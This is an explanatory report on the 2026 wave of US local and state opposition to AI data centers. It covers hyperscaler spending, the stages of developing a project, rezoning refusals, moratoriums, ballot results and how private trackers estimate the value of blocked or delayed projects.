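# The cost of local opposition to AI data centers in the United States in 2026

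## What was reported in April 2026, and how does a data center get built?

A data center is a building full of computer servers and the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Training AI models and answering users' requests both take large amounts of processing capacity, which the industry calls compute, and demand for it has set off a construction boom across the United States. The new buildings need land, water and a great deal of electricity. Many people who live near the proposed sites oppose construction. They have petitioned, packed council meetings and voted out officials who approved projects, and some local governments have responded by refusing permission or halting applications.

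In April 2026 the journalist Jon Martindale described a number of these disputes in Tom's Hardware's *Local political revolts threaten to derail US data center projects*. Several of his examples are government decisions. In February the city council of San Marcos, Texas, refused to rezone (change the permitted uses of) land for a 200-megawatt data center. Tulsa's council adopted a moratorium (a temporary halt) on new data centers through the end of the year. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium on facilities above 20 megawatts until October 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, according to The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects*. In Brown County, Wisconsin, landowners turned down offers of up to $120,000 an acre, and Cloverleaf Infrastructure, the developer linked to the offers, pulled out.

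Martindale's other examples concern the political mood. Voters in a small Missouri town removed half of their city council over a data center. In Virginia, voter support for data centers fell from 69% in 2023 to 35%. An Indianapolis council member who had voted for a project found bullet holes in his home and a threatening note. Martindale also wrote that half of all planned US data center builds were running late, but did not say how many of those delays residents had caused.

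According to the article's headline, mounting delays are "already costing AI hyperscalers billions". A hyperscaler is a company that runs computing at very large scale, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. The article contains no estimate of what any of them has lost. It comes closest when it remarks that residents are holding up tens of billions of dollars of investment, but that is money somebody meant to spend and has not spent. If a council refuses a $1.5 billion campus, the developer still has most of the $1.5 billion and can try another town. Its loss is whatever it had already sunk into the first site, plus the earnings it misses by opening later or not at all. The loss therefore depends on how far the project had got, and whether a hyperscaler bears any of it depends on who was funding the project.

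### The companies and their spending

The usual measure of the boom is capital spending, meaning money spent on long-lived assets such as land, buildings, power equipment and chips. In May 2026 the credit rating agency Moody's projected that six companies would spend $785 billion in 2026 and nearly $1 trillion in 2027, according to *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The six are the five hyperscalers above and CoreWeave, a smaller firm that rents out computing for AI. By December 1 Moody's had raised its projections to $800 billion for 2026 and more than $1 trillion for 2027, according to *穆迪预计美五大云厂商及CoreWeave明年资本支出超1万亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. The 2026 figure exceeds the $644 billion of cash flow, after dividends, that the companies generated in the twelve months to June, so they are borrowing to build.

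The companies' own forecasts are firmer evidence because each company reports a revised figure to its investors every quarter. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) added up the forecasts of the four largest spenders at three points in the year.

| Expected 2026 capital spending, $ billion | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
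| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

According to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026), the October total is nearly three times what the four spent two years earlier. Early hints from all four suggest that they expect to spend more again in 2027. S&P Global Ratings, another rating agency, projects a still larger sum in *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026), but it counts SpaceX instead of CoreWeave, and "by 2027" could mean one year's spending or a running total.

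The four companies spent over $210 billion between July and September, or about $2.3 billion a day. The loss of "billions" in the April headline could therefore be anything from a day's spending to serious damage, and we can't tell which without a number. The forecasts also rose by roughly $80 billion while councils were refusing projects. This is decent evidence that the opposition did not stop the boom, but weaker evidence that it did no harm, because nobody knows what the companies would have spent without it.

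Only Microsoft's figure has fallen since July. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that the company's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts spending had come in low partly because of delays in third-party capacity, and that demand still exceeded supply. Neither Chittum nor Fitzgerald ties those delays to residents or councils, but the episode shows how delays can affect a hyperscaler's accounts. The $5 billion cut is spending that Microsoft no longer expects to make in 2026, not a $5 billion loss.

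Most of the money goes into equipment rather than buildings. Google reported that about 65% of its third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment and 35% to data centers. AI servers contain accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's GPUs. A zoning refusal directly affects the spending on data centers, but it affects the spending on equipment only by leaving the servers with nowhere to be installed.

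### Who needs the building and who asks for the permit

The industry measures a data center by the electric power it can draw. According to the law firm Mintz (2026), one megawatt (MW) supports thousands of servers, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. Developers build gigawatt campuses almost exclusively for hyperscalers. The real estate firm JLL calculated that $710 billion of planned 2026 spending by the five largest hyperscalers could in theory support about 35 GW of new or refreshed capacity worldwide (Data Center Frontier, *Hyperscale and AI Demand Push North American Data Centers Toward Industrial Scale*). That is equivalent to 175 projects the size of the one San Marcos refused.

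A hyperscaler can get data center capacity by building its own facilities, known as self-build, or by renting space in a data center that another company owns, known as colocation. Hyperscalers occupy more than half of the world's data center space, and their leases often run for ten years or more, according to JLL figures that ION Analytics cites. Moody's put the data center leases that the five hyperscalers had signed but not yet begun at $1 trillion in mid-2026, 金融界 reported. Much of that total is for buildings that other companies have yet to finish.

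Those other companies are developers. The *2026 Data Center Survey Report* (2026) from the law firm Foley describes their job as securing land and permits and managing design and construction, and lists CyrusOne, QTS and Tract as examples. Funding comes from investment firms such as KKR and Blue Owl and, according to Moody's in Construction Dive, from bank loans, project finance (loans repaid from the project's own income) and equity from the developer or the tenant. A tenant can also be a part owner. Meta owns 20% of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion, and will pay rent on the same buildings once they open in 2028 and 2029.

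This division of labor matters for the April claim because the applicant for local approval is often not a hyperscaler. In San Marcos it was Highlander SM One LLC, and in Wisconsin it was Cloverleaf. Martindale names no hyperscaler as the applicant in any of the refused or abandoned projects he lists. Developers and their brokers face the opposition directly. Andy Cvengros, who helps lead JLL's data center practice, told Fortune (2026) of seven or eight recent deals in which opponents had gone door to door, handed out shirts or planted signs. For the hyperscaler, Lichtenberg argues, a blocked permit is "a routing problem, not a stop sign". That seems right for a company that has signed nothing and has other sites on offer, but less so for one that has signed a lease on a building that now cannot be built and has promised the capacity to its own customers.

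### One 200 MW project, stage by stage

The San Marcos proposal was for five buildings on roughly 200 acres, at a cost of $1.5 billion, according to Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion*. For 200 MW, that is $7.5 million per MW. Building on undeveloped land in the US and Canada costs $8.9 million to $23.3 million per MW without chips, according to figures from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield summarized in CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024*. Since the proposal falls below even that range, the $1.5 billion almost certainly leaves out the servers.

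JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Market Outlook* forecasts an average cost of $11.3 million per MW in 2026 for the building and its basic systems, or about $2.3 billion for a 200 MW project like this one. The tenant's equipment can add up to $25 million per MW, or another $5 billion. The building and equipment costs in the table below are based on these figures, while the cost of the earliest stage is a rough estimate.

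| Stage | Who decides | Typical time | Money committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land option and surveys | Landowner, developer | 3–6 months | A few million dollars |
| Rezoning | City council or county board | Part of 6–18 months for all approvals | Lawyers' and consultants' fees |
| Other permits | Local and state agencies | Same 6–18 months; longer for some air permits | Design and engineering fees |
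| Grid connection | Utility, regulators | 4 years or more | Studies first, then lines and substations |
| Equipment orders | Developer, lenders | 2–4 years for large transformers | First large part of the $2.3 billion |
| Construction | Developer, contractors | 12–24 months | About $2.3 billion by completion |
| Servers and chips | Hyperscaler | As the halls become ready | Up to $5 billion more |
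| Operation | Hyperscaler | Lease of 10 years or more | Rent and electricity |

**Land.** A developer usually wants control of a site before buying it. It pays the landowner a fee for an option, which is the right to buy at an agreed price by an agreed date, and it can still walk away. At the top price on offer in Wisconsin, 200 acres would cost $24 million, so an option fee of 5%, for example, would be $1.2 million. The developer also pays for surveys and for early talks with officials. Cloverleaf had done this sort of work around Edwardsville, Illinois, before filing any application, and opposition surfaced anyway.

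**Rezoning and other permits.** If the zoning does not already allow a data center, the developer has to ask elected officials to change it. Residents have the most say at this stage. In San Marcos, more than 100 residents spoke against the project, and the council voted 5–2 to refuse the zoning change. A developer that wins the vote still needs building permits and often an air permit, because many data centers contain equipment that produces emissions. Air permits alone can take months or years, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). Giga Energy, which sells power equipment to the industry, allows 6 to 18 months for zoning, environmental review and utility coordination combined, much of it overlapping with design. In ITPro's *The biggest hurdles for data center contruction*, Rob Laudati of the infrastructure firm Render Networks calls permits "the long pole in the tent"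 on almost every project.

**Grid connection.** Laudati's view is hard to reconcile with how long utilities take to connect a data center. To connect a large new customer, a utility has to study the load, plan transmission upgrades, buy equipment, build lines and substations, and get regulators' approval. This took 12 to 18 months in 2022 and now takes four years or more, according to Electrical Contractor, which attributes the increase to the size of AI projects and the number of requests. Giga Energy estimates that a data center takes only 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, which is possible only where power is already available or the developer generates its own on site. A six-month delay at the council postpones the opening by six months where power is ready, but may not postpone it at all where the grid connection takes four years and the developer can keep its place in the utility's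 queue.

**The decision to build.** Until this point, the developer has been paying for information and permissions. The large commitment comes at the final investment decision, when the owners and lenders confirm that the project has its funding, its permits and, usually, some commitment from a tenant. Mastt's *Data Center Development*, a guide from a company that sells to construction managers, advises against any site work or building contract before then. But transformers take a long time to arrive, and a developer that orders one only when construction starts may finish the building with no way to power it. Developers are therefore tempted to reserve equipment early, which means they lose more money if the project is refused.

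**Construction.** Spread evenly over 12 to 24 months, $2.3 billion is between $94 million and $188 million a month. Everything the developer spent before the council's vote, even if surveys and lawyers came to many times the option fee, would probably not pay for one week of construction. A developer that had bought its land outright would have more at stake, though it could sell the land again. Cushman & Wakefield puts site acquisition at 7% of the cost of a new build, or about $160 million here, far above the Wisconsin price. Construction speed varies a good deal within a single company. SynMax, which monitored 138 projects due to open in 2025, found that Meta had the fastest single project but a slower average than the industry, and concluded that the method of construction matters more than who is building.

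**Servers and operation.** In a rented building, the tenant usually installs and pays for its own servers. They are the most expensive part of the project, the last to arrive, and the easiest to move. A hyperscaler that loses a site early can put the same chips in another building if it has one with power. Once the servers are running, the hyperscaler can use the compute or sell it, and the developer can start repaying its lenders from the rent.

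## How do residents and governments stop or slow a data center?

Residents' most common complaint is the price of electricity. Researchers at four universities project that data centers will raise average electricity costs by 6% to 29% by 2030, with Virginia and Texas most affected (Korolov, *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*, 2026). Voters also worry about water, land, and noise from cooling systems and generators (Trapnell, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, 2026). In the newest national poll, by Embold Research, 71% of Americans opposed data center construction in their area, up from 42% in summer 2025. In a March 2026 Gallup poll, seven in ten respondents opposed building AI data centers in their area, and 48% of all respondents were strongly opposed (Washington Examiner, *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers*,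 2026). Both questions were about the respondent's own area, so neither poll measured how many people want fewer data centers overall. A Bowling Green State University poll in October came closer to measuring this, finding that 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction.

Most of the methods below work only before a government has approved the project, which is also when a refusal costs the developer least.

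### Refusals and withdrawals

Residents can stop a data center most directly by persuading elected officials to refuse to rezone the land. One vote can end the project, as it did in San Marcos, Texas, in February 2026, although the developer has usually spent months on the application by then. Courts seldom reverse such votes. Bommarito explains in *Moratorium Nation* (2026), a survey of moratoriums and the law behind them, that courts have let a zoning decision stand if reasonable people could disagree about it since *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty* in 1926.

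Officials can also refuse a project before they consider rezoning. In Prince William County, Virginia, the developer of a proposed campus of nearly 2,000 acres called Dulles South first needed the county to change its long-range plan for the land from farming and forestry to industrial and mixed uses. The supervisors rejected the change 8–0 after a five-hour hearing. WTOP, in *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans*, calls that rare for data center proposals. Such refusals apply only to the land in question and don't affect approved projects.

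Many developers withdraw before the vote, as Cloverleaf did in Wisconsin. They can do so immediately and propose the same plan somewhere with less opposition. One project that met resistance in Memphis moved across the state line, according to the AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*. A developer usually loses little by withdrawing at this stage because it has no approval to give up.

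A town may still restrict data centers after a developer withdraws. In Monterey Park, California, the city council adopted a 45-day moratorium even after a developer dropped its plan for a 49.9 MW data center, as CommercialSearch reports in *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?* In June 2026, voters approved a permanent ban with 88% of the vote, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026).

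### Moratoriums

A moratorium gives a local government time to study the effects of data centers and write permanent rules. Most last 6 to 12 months, according to the web page for Bommarito's *Moratorium Nation* dataset (2026), but lengths vary widely, and Huron County, Michigan, chose three years. Adopting a moratorium is much quicker than rewriting a zoning code, though state law may require public notice, a hearing or more than a simple majority.

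Tulsa's moratorium lets major projects already in development go ahead, according to News From The States. The board of Dane County, Wisconsin, voted for a stricter one on June 4. It stops the county from accepting applications or granting zoning permits for hyperscale data centers for 18 months, WisPolitics (2026) reported, so a developer that had applied but not yet received its permit would have to wait. The moratorium covers only unincorporated areas, meaning land outside any city or village.

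Many moratoriums look stricter as written than Tulsa's. Bommarito analyzed 348 texts, some of them on solar farms and other facilities, and found that 77% contain no exemptions and 59% do not define what they prohibit. But a developer that already has its permits often has a vested right, a legal right to finish under the rules that applied when it got them. A local government that ignores that right may have to pay compensation, so Bommarito advises officials to exempt existing facilities, permitted projects and applications that were substantially complete before the moratorium began.

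In September 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that only 1.5 GW of the roughly 20 GW planned in areas with local restrictions faced delay. Most of the rest already had legal protection or would not need the affected approval until the pause had expired, according to *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026). In October, the firm raised its estimate to three delayed projects, totaling about 2.3 GW out of 21 GW, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Both estimates are forecasts by a firm that sells data on the industry, but the explanation fits how moratoriums work.

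### How many moratoriums are there?

Local governments passed 173 new data center moratoriums in June 2026, compared with 8 in June 2025. Davis and Olson (2026) charted these figures in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*, using data from Bommarito's *Survey of Data Center Moratoria*, a paper on the research site SSRN.

This count weighs every moratorium equally, so one in a rural township counts as much as the one-year halt Denver's council unanimously adopted in 2026. The survey's April edition lists 222 moratoriums in 30 states. Most are on data centers, but the total also includes moratoriums on solar farms, wind turbines, battery storage and cryptocurrency mining. Bommarito describes all 222 as enacted, but his dataset classes 24 as pending or proposed and 50 as replaced, expired or rescinded, which leaves 148 in force. Davis and Olson label their monthly chart as showing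 only data center moratoriums.

Other trackers report different totals. *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) includes permanent bans. GatherGov, a company that searches public meeting records, counts cities and counties that have adopted a moratorium. Korolov cites a tracker that lists places where a moratorium is in effect.

| Source | What it counts | Period or date | Total |
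|---|---|---|---|
| Bommarito, April edition | Moratoriums on data centers, energy projects and crypto mining, including 24 pending or proposed | 2018 to April 2026 | 222 |
| Chang | Data center bans and moratoriums | 2023 to June 2026 | More than 300 |
| Korolov | Jurisdictions with a moratorium, besides New York State | August 2026 | 127 |
| GatherGov | Jurisdictions that adopted a moratorium | January to early September 2026 | 270 |
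| Davis and Olson | Local moratoriums | October 2026 | More than 300 |

The June figure is hard to reconcile with some of these counts. It would make up nearly two-thirds of GatherGov's total for eight months, and it exceeds the 130 moratoriums of all kinds that Bommarito recorded for January through April. June may have been exceptional, or his later edition may have included small townships that others missed. In Michigan, for example, he had found 34 data center moratoriums by April, while News From The States put the number at roughly 20 that spring. Every tracker shows that moratoriums multiplied in 2026, but the size of the June jump is less certain.

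Local moratoriums on data centers have spread widely and quickly. By August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction (Aton, *Coming to a county near you*, 2026). Almost 40 local governments in Georgia had approved some form of moratorium (Route Fifty, *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds*, 2026), and nearly a third of Indiana's counties had moved to restrict data centers (Inside INdiana Business, *Nearly a third of Indiana counties have moved to restrict data centers*, 2026). In one week of September, eight more jurisdictions approved moratoriums and Woodford County adopted Kentucky's first permanent ban (Urbano, *Data Centers*, 2026). Memphis considered a one-year moratorium in the fall but settled for a shorter pause (BD+C, *Memphis opts for short-term data center pause instead of one-year moratorium*, 2026).

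None of these totals measures how many projects were stopped. Johnson County, Iowa, adopted a one-year moratorium in 2025, although a county supervisor told Heatmap that developers had shown almost no interest in the area. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports that such preemptive restrictions have become more common. They may steer developers away from a county before anyone files an application, but they impose no loss on developers that had never chosen a site there.

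### Can Loudoun County pause?

A pause would matter far more in Loudoun County, Virginia, the largest data center market in the world, which has more than 250 facilities, according to News From The States' *Loudoun County, other Virginia localities consider hitting the brakes on data center* (2026). On July 22, its Board of Supervisors voted 6–1 to have staff study a halt to processing all data center applications, including those for electrical substations, until the county finishes its new zoning standards in spring 2027, according to Venable's *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026). The vote did not itself start a pause. The board told staff to return on September 15 with a legal analysis and an agenda item establishing the pause, according to w.media's *Data center capital Loudoun County moves to pause new data center builds* (2026).

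State law can prevent local governments from imposing a moratorium. County Attorney Leo Rogers told the board that moratoriums are illegal in Virginia except in narrow circumstances. Virginia follows Dillon's Rule, under which a local government has only the powers the state has given it. In 1975 the state's Supreme Court struck down a freeze on development plans in neighboring Fairfax County because no state law authorized it. Pennsylvania also prohibits local moratoriums, according to Bommarito.

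Loudoun had already adopted a slower method that Virginia law does allow. Until 2025 a data center was a by-right use in several of the county's zoning districts, so county staff approved plans that met the written standards without a political vote. On March 18, 2025, the board of supervisors voted 7–2 to require public hearings and a board vote. It exempted certain projects whose applications had arrived before February 12, as McGuireWoods explains in *Loudoun County Eliminates By-Right Use for Data Centers, Increasing Development Hurdles*.

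The exemption has been hard to revoke. In 2026 two supervisors proposed requiring the new hearings and a final vote for 23 exempted projects that had not been built. The board delayed its decision and asked the county attorney for advice because members wanted to avoid lawsuits, FOX 5 DC reported in *Vote delayed on proposal to halt Loudoun County data center projects*. A halt to new applications would also not stop data centers already under construction, though it could stall a project still waiting for its site plan or substation.

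Neighboring Prince William County is doing the same. On June 9, its supervisors voted to reconsider which data centers can be built by right in the zone the county set aside for them, and asked staff to give the work "the highest priority" (Prince William County, 2026).

### What can opponents do after approval?

Once officials have approved a project, residents can vote them out. In Festus, Missouri, the small town in the April reports, half the council lost their seats. *Anti-Data-Center Revolt Gains Traction*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that voters removed every council member who had voted for a $6 billion data center there, whose operator had not been publicly identified. Both accounts can be true if only half the seats were up for election, as is common in American cities. Opponents must wait for the next election, and the result does not cancel the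 approval. But new members can refuse whatever the developer still needs from the city, and officials elsewhere may become more reluctant to approve data centers.

A referendum puts the decision to voters. Opponents typically need months to gather signatures and get a measure on the ballot. By April 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, had voted two to one to require voter approval before the city grants tax incentives to large projects. Business groups challenged the measure in court. At the time, a 1.3 GW data center for Oracle and OpenAI was under construction in the city. The measure covers incentives, not building permits, so it does not stop that project, but it could make the next one more expensive.

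Neighbors can sue to void a data center's rezoning, often arguing that officials skipped a required step. In August 2025 a Virginia judge voided the rezoning for the Digital Gateway, a huge planned campus in Prince William County, because the county had not properly advertised the public hearing. Such cases can last a year or more with appeals. Even a weak case may delay a project if lenders won't fund construction until the court rules. Developers also sue, usually when officials reject a project.

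Residents can also object to a state permit for air emissions or water discharge, since agencies generally take public comments before issuing one. Objectors can ask for a hearing, demand stricter limits and appeal, which can add months. An objection can delay a project that has already won its local vote but still lacks the permit. Davis and Olson list permitting trouble, local opposition and power supply as the three causes of delay for Project Jupiter, a $165 billion project in New Mexico.

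### New York, Texas and Oregon

Governors oversee the agencies that issue those permits. In 2026 three states stopped issuing some of them to data centers, and these decisions affect much more capacity than a typical county moratorium does.

New York acted first, on July 14, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order pausing environmental permits for data centers that draw 50 MW or more. The pause can last up to a year while the state writes new rules (Jackson and Bernard, *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). SemiAnalysis estimates that it has delayed nearly 1 GW. By comparison, more than 12 GW of large projects, not all of them data centers, were seeking grid connections in the state (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). A gap is expected because many projects in a connection queue are years from needing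 an environmental permit, and some will never go ahead. Data centers that already have their permits can continue, but those with only local approval may have to wait.

New York's legislature wants to go further. In June it passed its own one-year pause, which would apply to data centers of 20 MW or more, according to Engineering Inc.'s *Pausing Progress?* On December 2, lawmakers and campaigners rallied for a bill that would impose strict regulations and was on its way to Governor Hochul's desk (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*).

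Texas matters more for the national total, because SemiAnalysis expects it to add close to 30% of new US capacity in 2028. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the projects waiting to connect to the grid, and new data center connections stopped until it was finished. Developers might still avoid the wait by generating their own power on site. But on September 21, the state froze permits from its environmental regulator, the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, which blocked that option for any developer that still needed a permit for its generators.

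The harm from the freeze depends on how long it lasts. The grid operator, ERCOT, planned to file its audit report on December 10, but the filing does not restart permitting. A separate review of water use must also finish, and the state must decide to resume permitting. Each project then still needs its own permit. Barkin and colleagues think some projects' schedules could absorb the delay if permitting restarted around December. If the freeze lasted through the legislative session that ends on May 31, 2027, it would last about eight months, or nearly a year if it continued until any new laws took effect.

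The Texas measures can affect a project that its city or county approved long ago, but they do not revoke permits the developer already holds. They are a less clear case of local opposition than a refused rezoning because the state is reviewing electricity and water supplies rather than responding to one community's objection.

Oregon took similar action on a smaller scale. It had already stopped projects involving state land, and on October 9 it extended the freeze to air and water-discharge permits until July 1, 2027. DCD calls this a "de facto data center moratorium" in *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*. As in Texas, a project that still needs one of these permits must wait even if its local government has approved it.

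Pennsylvania has made local consent a condition of state permits, according to McGuireWoods. Pennsylvania towns cannot adopt a moratorium, but they can block individual projects by withholding consent.

### Maine's vetoed bill

Maine nearly had a statewide moratorium three months before New York. The legislature passed the bill, LD 307, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026. The bill would also have created a council to study how data centers affect the grid and electricity prices.

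Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), a report on the opposition, says that Maine came "within one House vote" of a statewide ban. The report covers January through March, before the veto, so the phrase probably means that the House still had to hold one more vote on the bill. It cannot mean that the bill failed by a single legislator's vote if both chambers passed it. On this reading, the report is consistent with the legislature later passing the bill and the governor vetoing it.

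Other legislatures have considered similar bills. Data Center Watch counted statewide moratorium proposals in 14 states in early 2026, and Engineering Inc. later put the number at 15. Their scope varies widely. According to the Rockefeller Institute, a South Carolina bill would bar local approvals for data centers of 5 MW or more, while a Vermont bill would start at 100 MW but last until 2030. In October a Virginia senator proposed a three-year statewide halt, DCD reported. The legislature could enact one even though Virginia's counties lack the power to do so.

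### The November 2026 ballots

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and opponents won 40 of them. The results below come from a count by the election site Ballotpedia, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026).

| Measure | Number | Places | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Approved |
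| Partial ban | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | Approved |
| Zoning for previously unzoned areas | 2 | Adams County, Ohio | Approved |
| Public vote on large developments | 2 | Grove City, Ohio; Janesville, Wisconsin | Approved |
| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Perry, Ohio | Approved |
| Advisory question against data centers | 2 | Illinois | Approved |
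| Advisory question in favor | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Defeated |
| Rezoning that would allow data centers | 4 | Wilmington, Ohio | Defeated |
| Permission for a site, or terms for a developer | 2 | Boulder City, Nevada; Ashville, Ohio | Defeated |
| Review of certain developments | 1 | Harwood, North Dakota | Defeated |

Harwood was the opponents' only loss. They had also won all six local votes held earlier in the year. Measures tend to reach the ballot where people have already organized, so these results are a weaker guide to national opinion than the polls. Just over half of the measures were in Ohio, and nine of the 41 were advisory. Ballotpedia calls a ban "partial" if it has narrow exceptions or if it covers only large data centers, so a partial ban can still be severe. Trapnell reports that Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, all in Ohio, banned data centers that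 use more than 25 MW. That would rule out almost any building meant for training AI models.

Only a few of the votes concerned a particular site or developer. Wilmington's voters kept four areas residential, and Ashville's rejected the terms for the village's talks with the data center company EdgeConneX. In Janesville, Viridian Partners has proposed an $8 billion, 800 MW campus on a former General Motors site. The new rule requires a public vote on any development there that costs more than $450 million, so Viridian can still pursue the project but now needs voters' approval. The developers of these projects were still seeking permission. The general bans also mainly affect future applications, since a developer with a vested right could challenge any attempt to apply a ban to its project.

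More votes were due in December. Clarksville, Arkansas, was to vote on two measures about bonds for data centers, and Mandan, North Dakota, was to vote on whether to prohibit data centers.

The same election gave opponents a chance to influence state policy. Barkin and colleagues looked at the 20 nominees for governor in ten states with large amounts of data center capacity planned for 2028. Nine wanted to pause new construction, and the other 11 wanted to attach conditions. Support for each position was split about evenly between the parties. Conditions may make a data center more expensive, but a developer can meet them by paying for grid upgrades or changing its cooling system, while it cannot proceed if the state refuses to issue a permit.

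### Proposals for a national moratorium

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a national moratorium, S.4214, on March 25, 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version, H.R.9442, on June 24 with nine cosponsors. The bills would stop construction and upgrades of the AI data centers they cover until Congress passes safeguards and "expressly terminates" the moratorium, according to the policy newsletter Debate Arguments.

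A federal halt to construction would go much further than the local and state measures. Most of those have an end date and exempt projects that already have permits, whereas a federal halt would apply even to sites where a developer has already spent hundreds of millions of dollars. It would also prevent developers from moving to the next county. The AI Now Institute, which supports a federal moratorium, mainly argues that a local ban can push a project into a neighboring area with weaker protections, and that a data center in one town can raise electricity bills across the region its utility serves.

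The bills have little chance of becoming law soon. President Trump wants data centers built quickly, and nine cosponsors is few in a House of 435 members. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

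## How many projects have been blocked or delayed, and what are they worth?

Most published figures come from three private trackers. Data Center Watch counts projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. Heatmap Pro, the research service of the climate news site Heatmap, counts only cancellations. Relae, a climate consultancy formerly known as Carbon Direct, released a list in July 2026 that mixed cancelled and stalled projects. In November it released a count of projects that opponents had stopped between July and September.

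Two other estimates differ widely from these. The research firm STL Partners estimates that public opposition has disrupted about $77 billion of US investment, according to The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects* (2026). SemiAnalysis counts only projects that local restrictions are holding up.

In the table below, Data Center Watch's 2025 total and Heatmap Pro's first-quarter figure come from Fortune (2026). Heatmap Pro's 2025 figures come from Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026), and Data Center Watch's second-quarter figures come from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

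| Tracker | Period | Projects | Value, $ billion | Capacity, GW | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | 48 or more | 156 | – | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | 75 or more | About 130 | – | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | 45 | 68 | – | Blocked or delayed |
| Heatmap Pro | 2025 | 25 or more | – | 4.7 or more | Cancelled |
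| Heatmap Pro | January–March 2026 | More than 20 | – | – | Cancelled |
| Relae | January 2024 to mid-May 2026 | 46 | 137–172 | 8.2 (15 projects) | AI projects cancelled, withdrawn or stalled |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | 16 | 64 | – | Stopped |
| STL Partners | Published October 2026 | – | About 77 | – | Delayed or cancelled |
| SemiAnalysis | October 2026 | 3 | – | 2.3 | Delayed by local restrictions |

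Adding the rows together would count many projects more than once.

### Who runs the trackers?

Data Center Watch is a research project of 10a Labs, an AI intelligence company. It calls its research "objective, fact-based, and nonpartisan", although Relae's July report lists it as an advocacy and reporting initiative. It tracks opposition groups, petitions, public hearings and legislation, and it publishes its main totals for free but charges for the details. Its *Q2 2025 Update* sold for $2,500, and the project-level data for the first quarter of 2026 are in a report priced on request. In its free summary for that quarter, Data Center Watch does not define "delayed" or explain the dollar values.

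Heatmap Pro also sells its research. It looks for cancellations in press coverage and reports not the projects' budgets but how much electricity they would have used. According to Gizmodo, it was tracking 770 planned data centers, of which 99, or about one in eight, faced opposition.

Relae advises developers on how to deal with communities, and its clients for climate services include Microsoft. All three trackers therefore sell to people who worry about local opposition, which gives them some reason to make it look serious. But SemiAnalysis, which has the lowest count, sells data to the same industry, so these commercial ties are a poor basis for choosing between the figures.

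Relae is the most open about its methods. *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026) lists the criteria for the July list. A project had to come from a major technology or AI company, or be publicly described as serving AI. If the developer had disclosed a capacity, it had to be at least 100 MW. Community opposition also had to be "a primary or substantial cause" of the outcome. Relae left out projects that failed because of financing or the grid connection, even if residents were protesting at the time.

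Deciding why a project was withdrawn still takes judgment. Developers often give a business reason, and Relae included such projects if it thought organized opposition had been decisive. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a typical hard case. Natelli Investments dropped a 250 MW data center in Wake County, North Carolina, and blamed zoning changes that had delayed construction. Residents had also been protesting and petitioning against the project. Whether opposition stopped it depends on why the zoning changed and whether Natelli would have waited if residents had not objected.

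The trackers also use each other's data. Relae took its first list of candidates partly from Data Center Watch and Heatmap Pro, then checked each case itself. Its report gives 6 cancellations in 2024, 25 in 2025 and more than 20 in the first months of 2026. That totals more than 51, but Relae's own list has only 46 projects, including stalled ones. The first two numbers are identical to Heatmap Pro's, which Gutierrez cites, so an article that cites both trackers for the quadrupling of cancellations in 2025 is probably citing the same count twice.

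### How does a project get its dollar value?

Relae used the developer's announced budget for 24 projects and the midpoint of an announced range for two. For six others it multiplied the announced capacity by $12 million per MW, and for four it multiplied the floor area by $1,750 per square foot. The other 11 had no usable figure and add nothing to the total. These groups add up to 47 projects, one more than the list contains. Relae excluded an Oregon project because its outcome dated from 2023, but may have left it in the breakdown.

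The resulting estimate is $137 billion to $172 billion. The figure that Relae publicizes, "more than $170 billion", is the top of the range.

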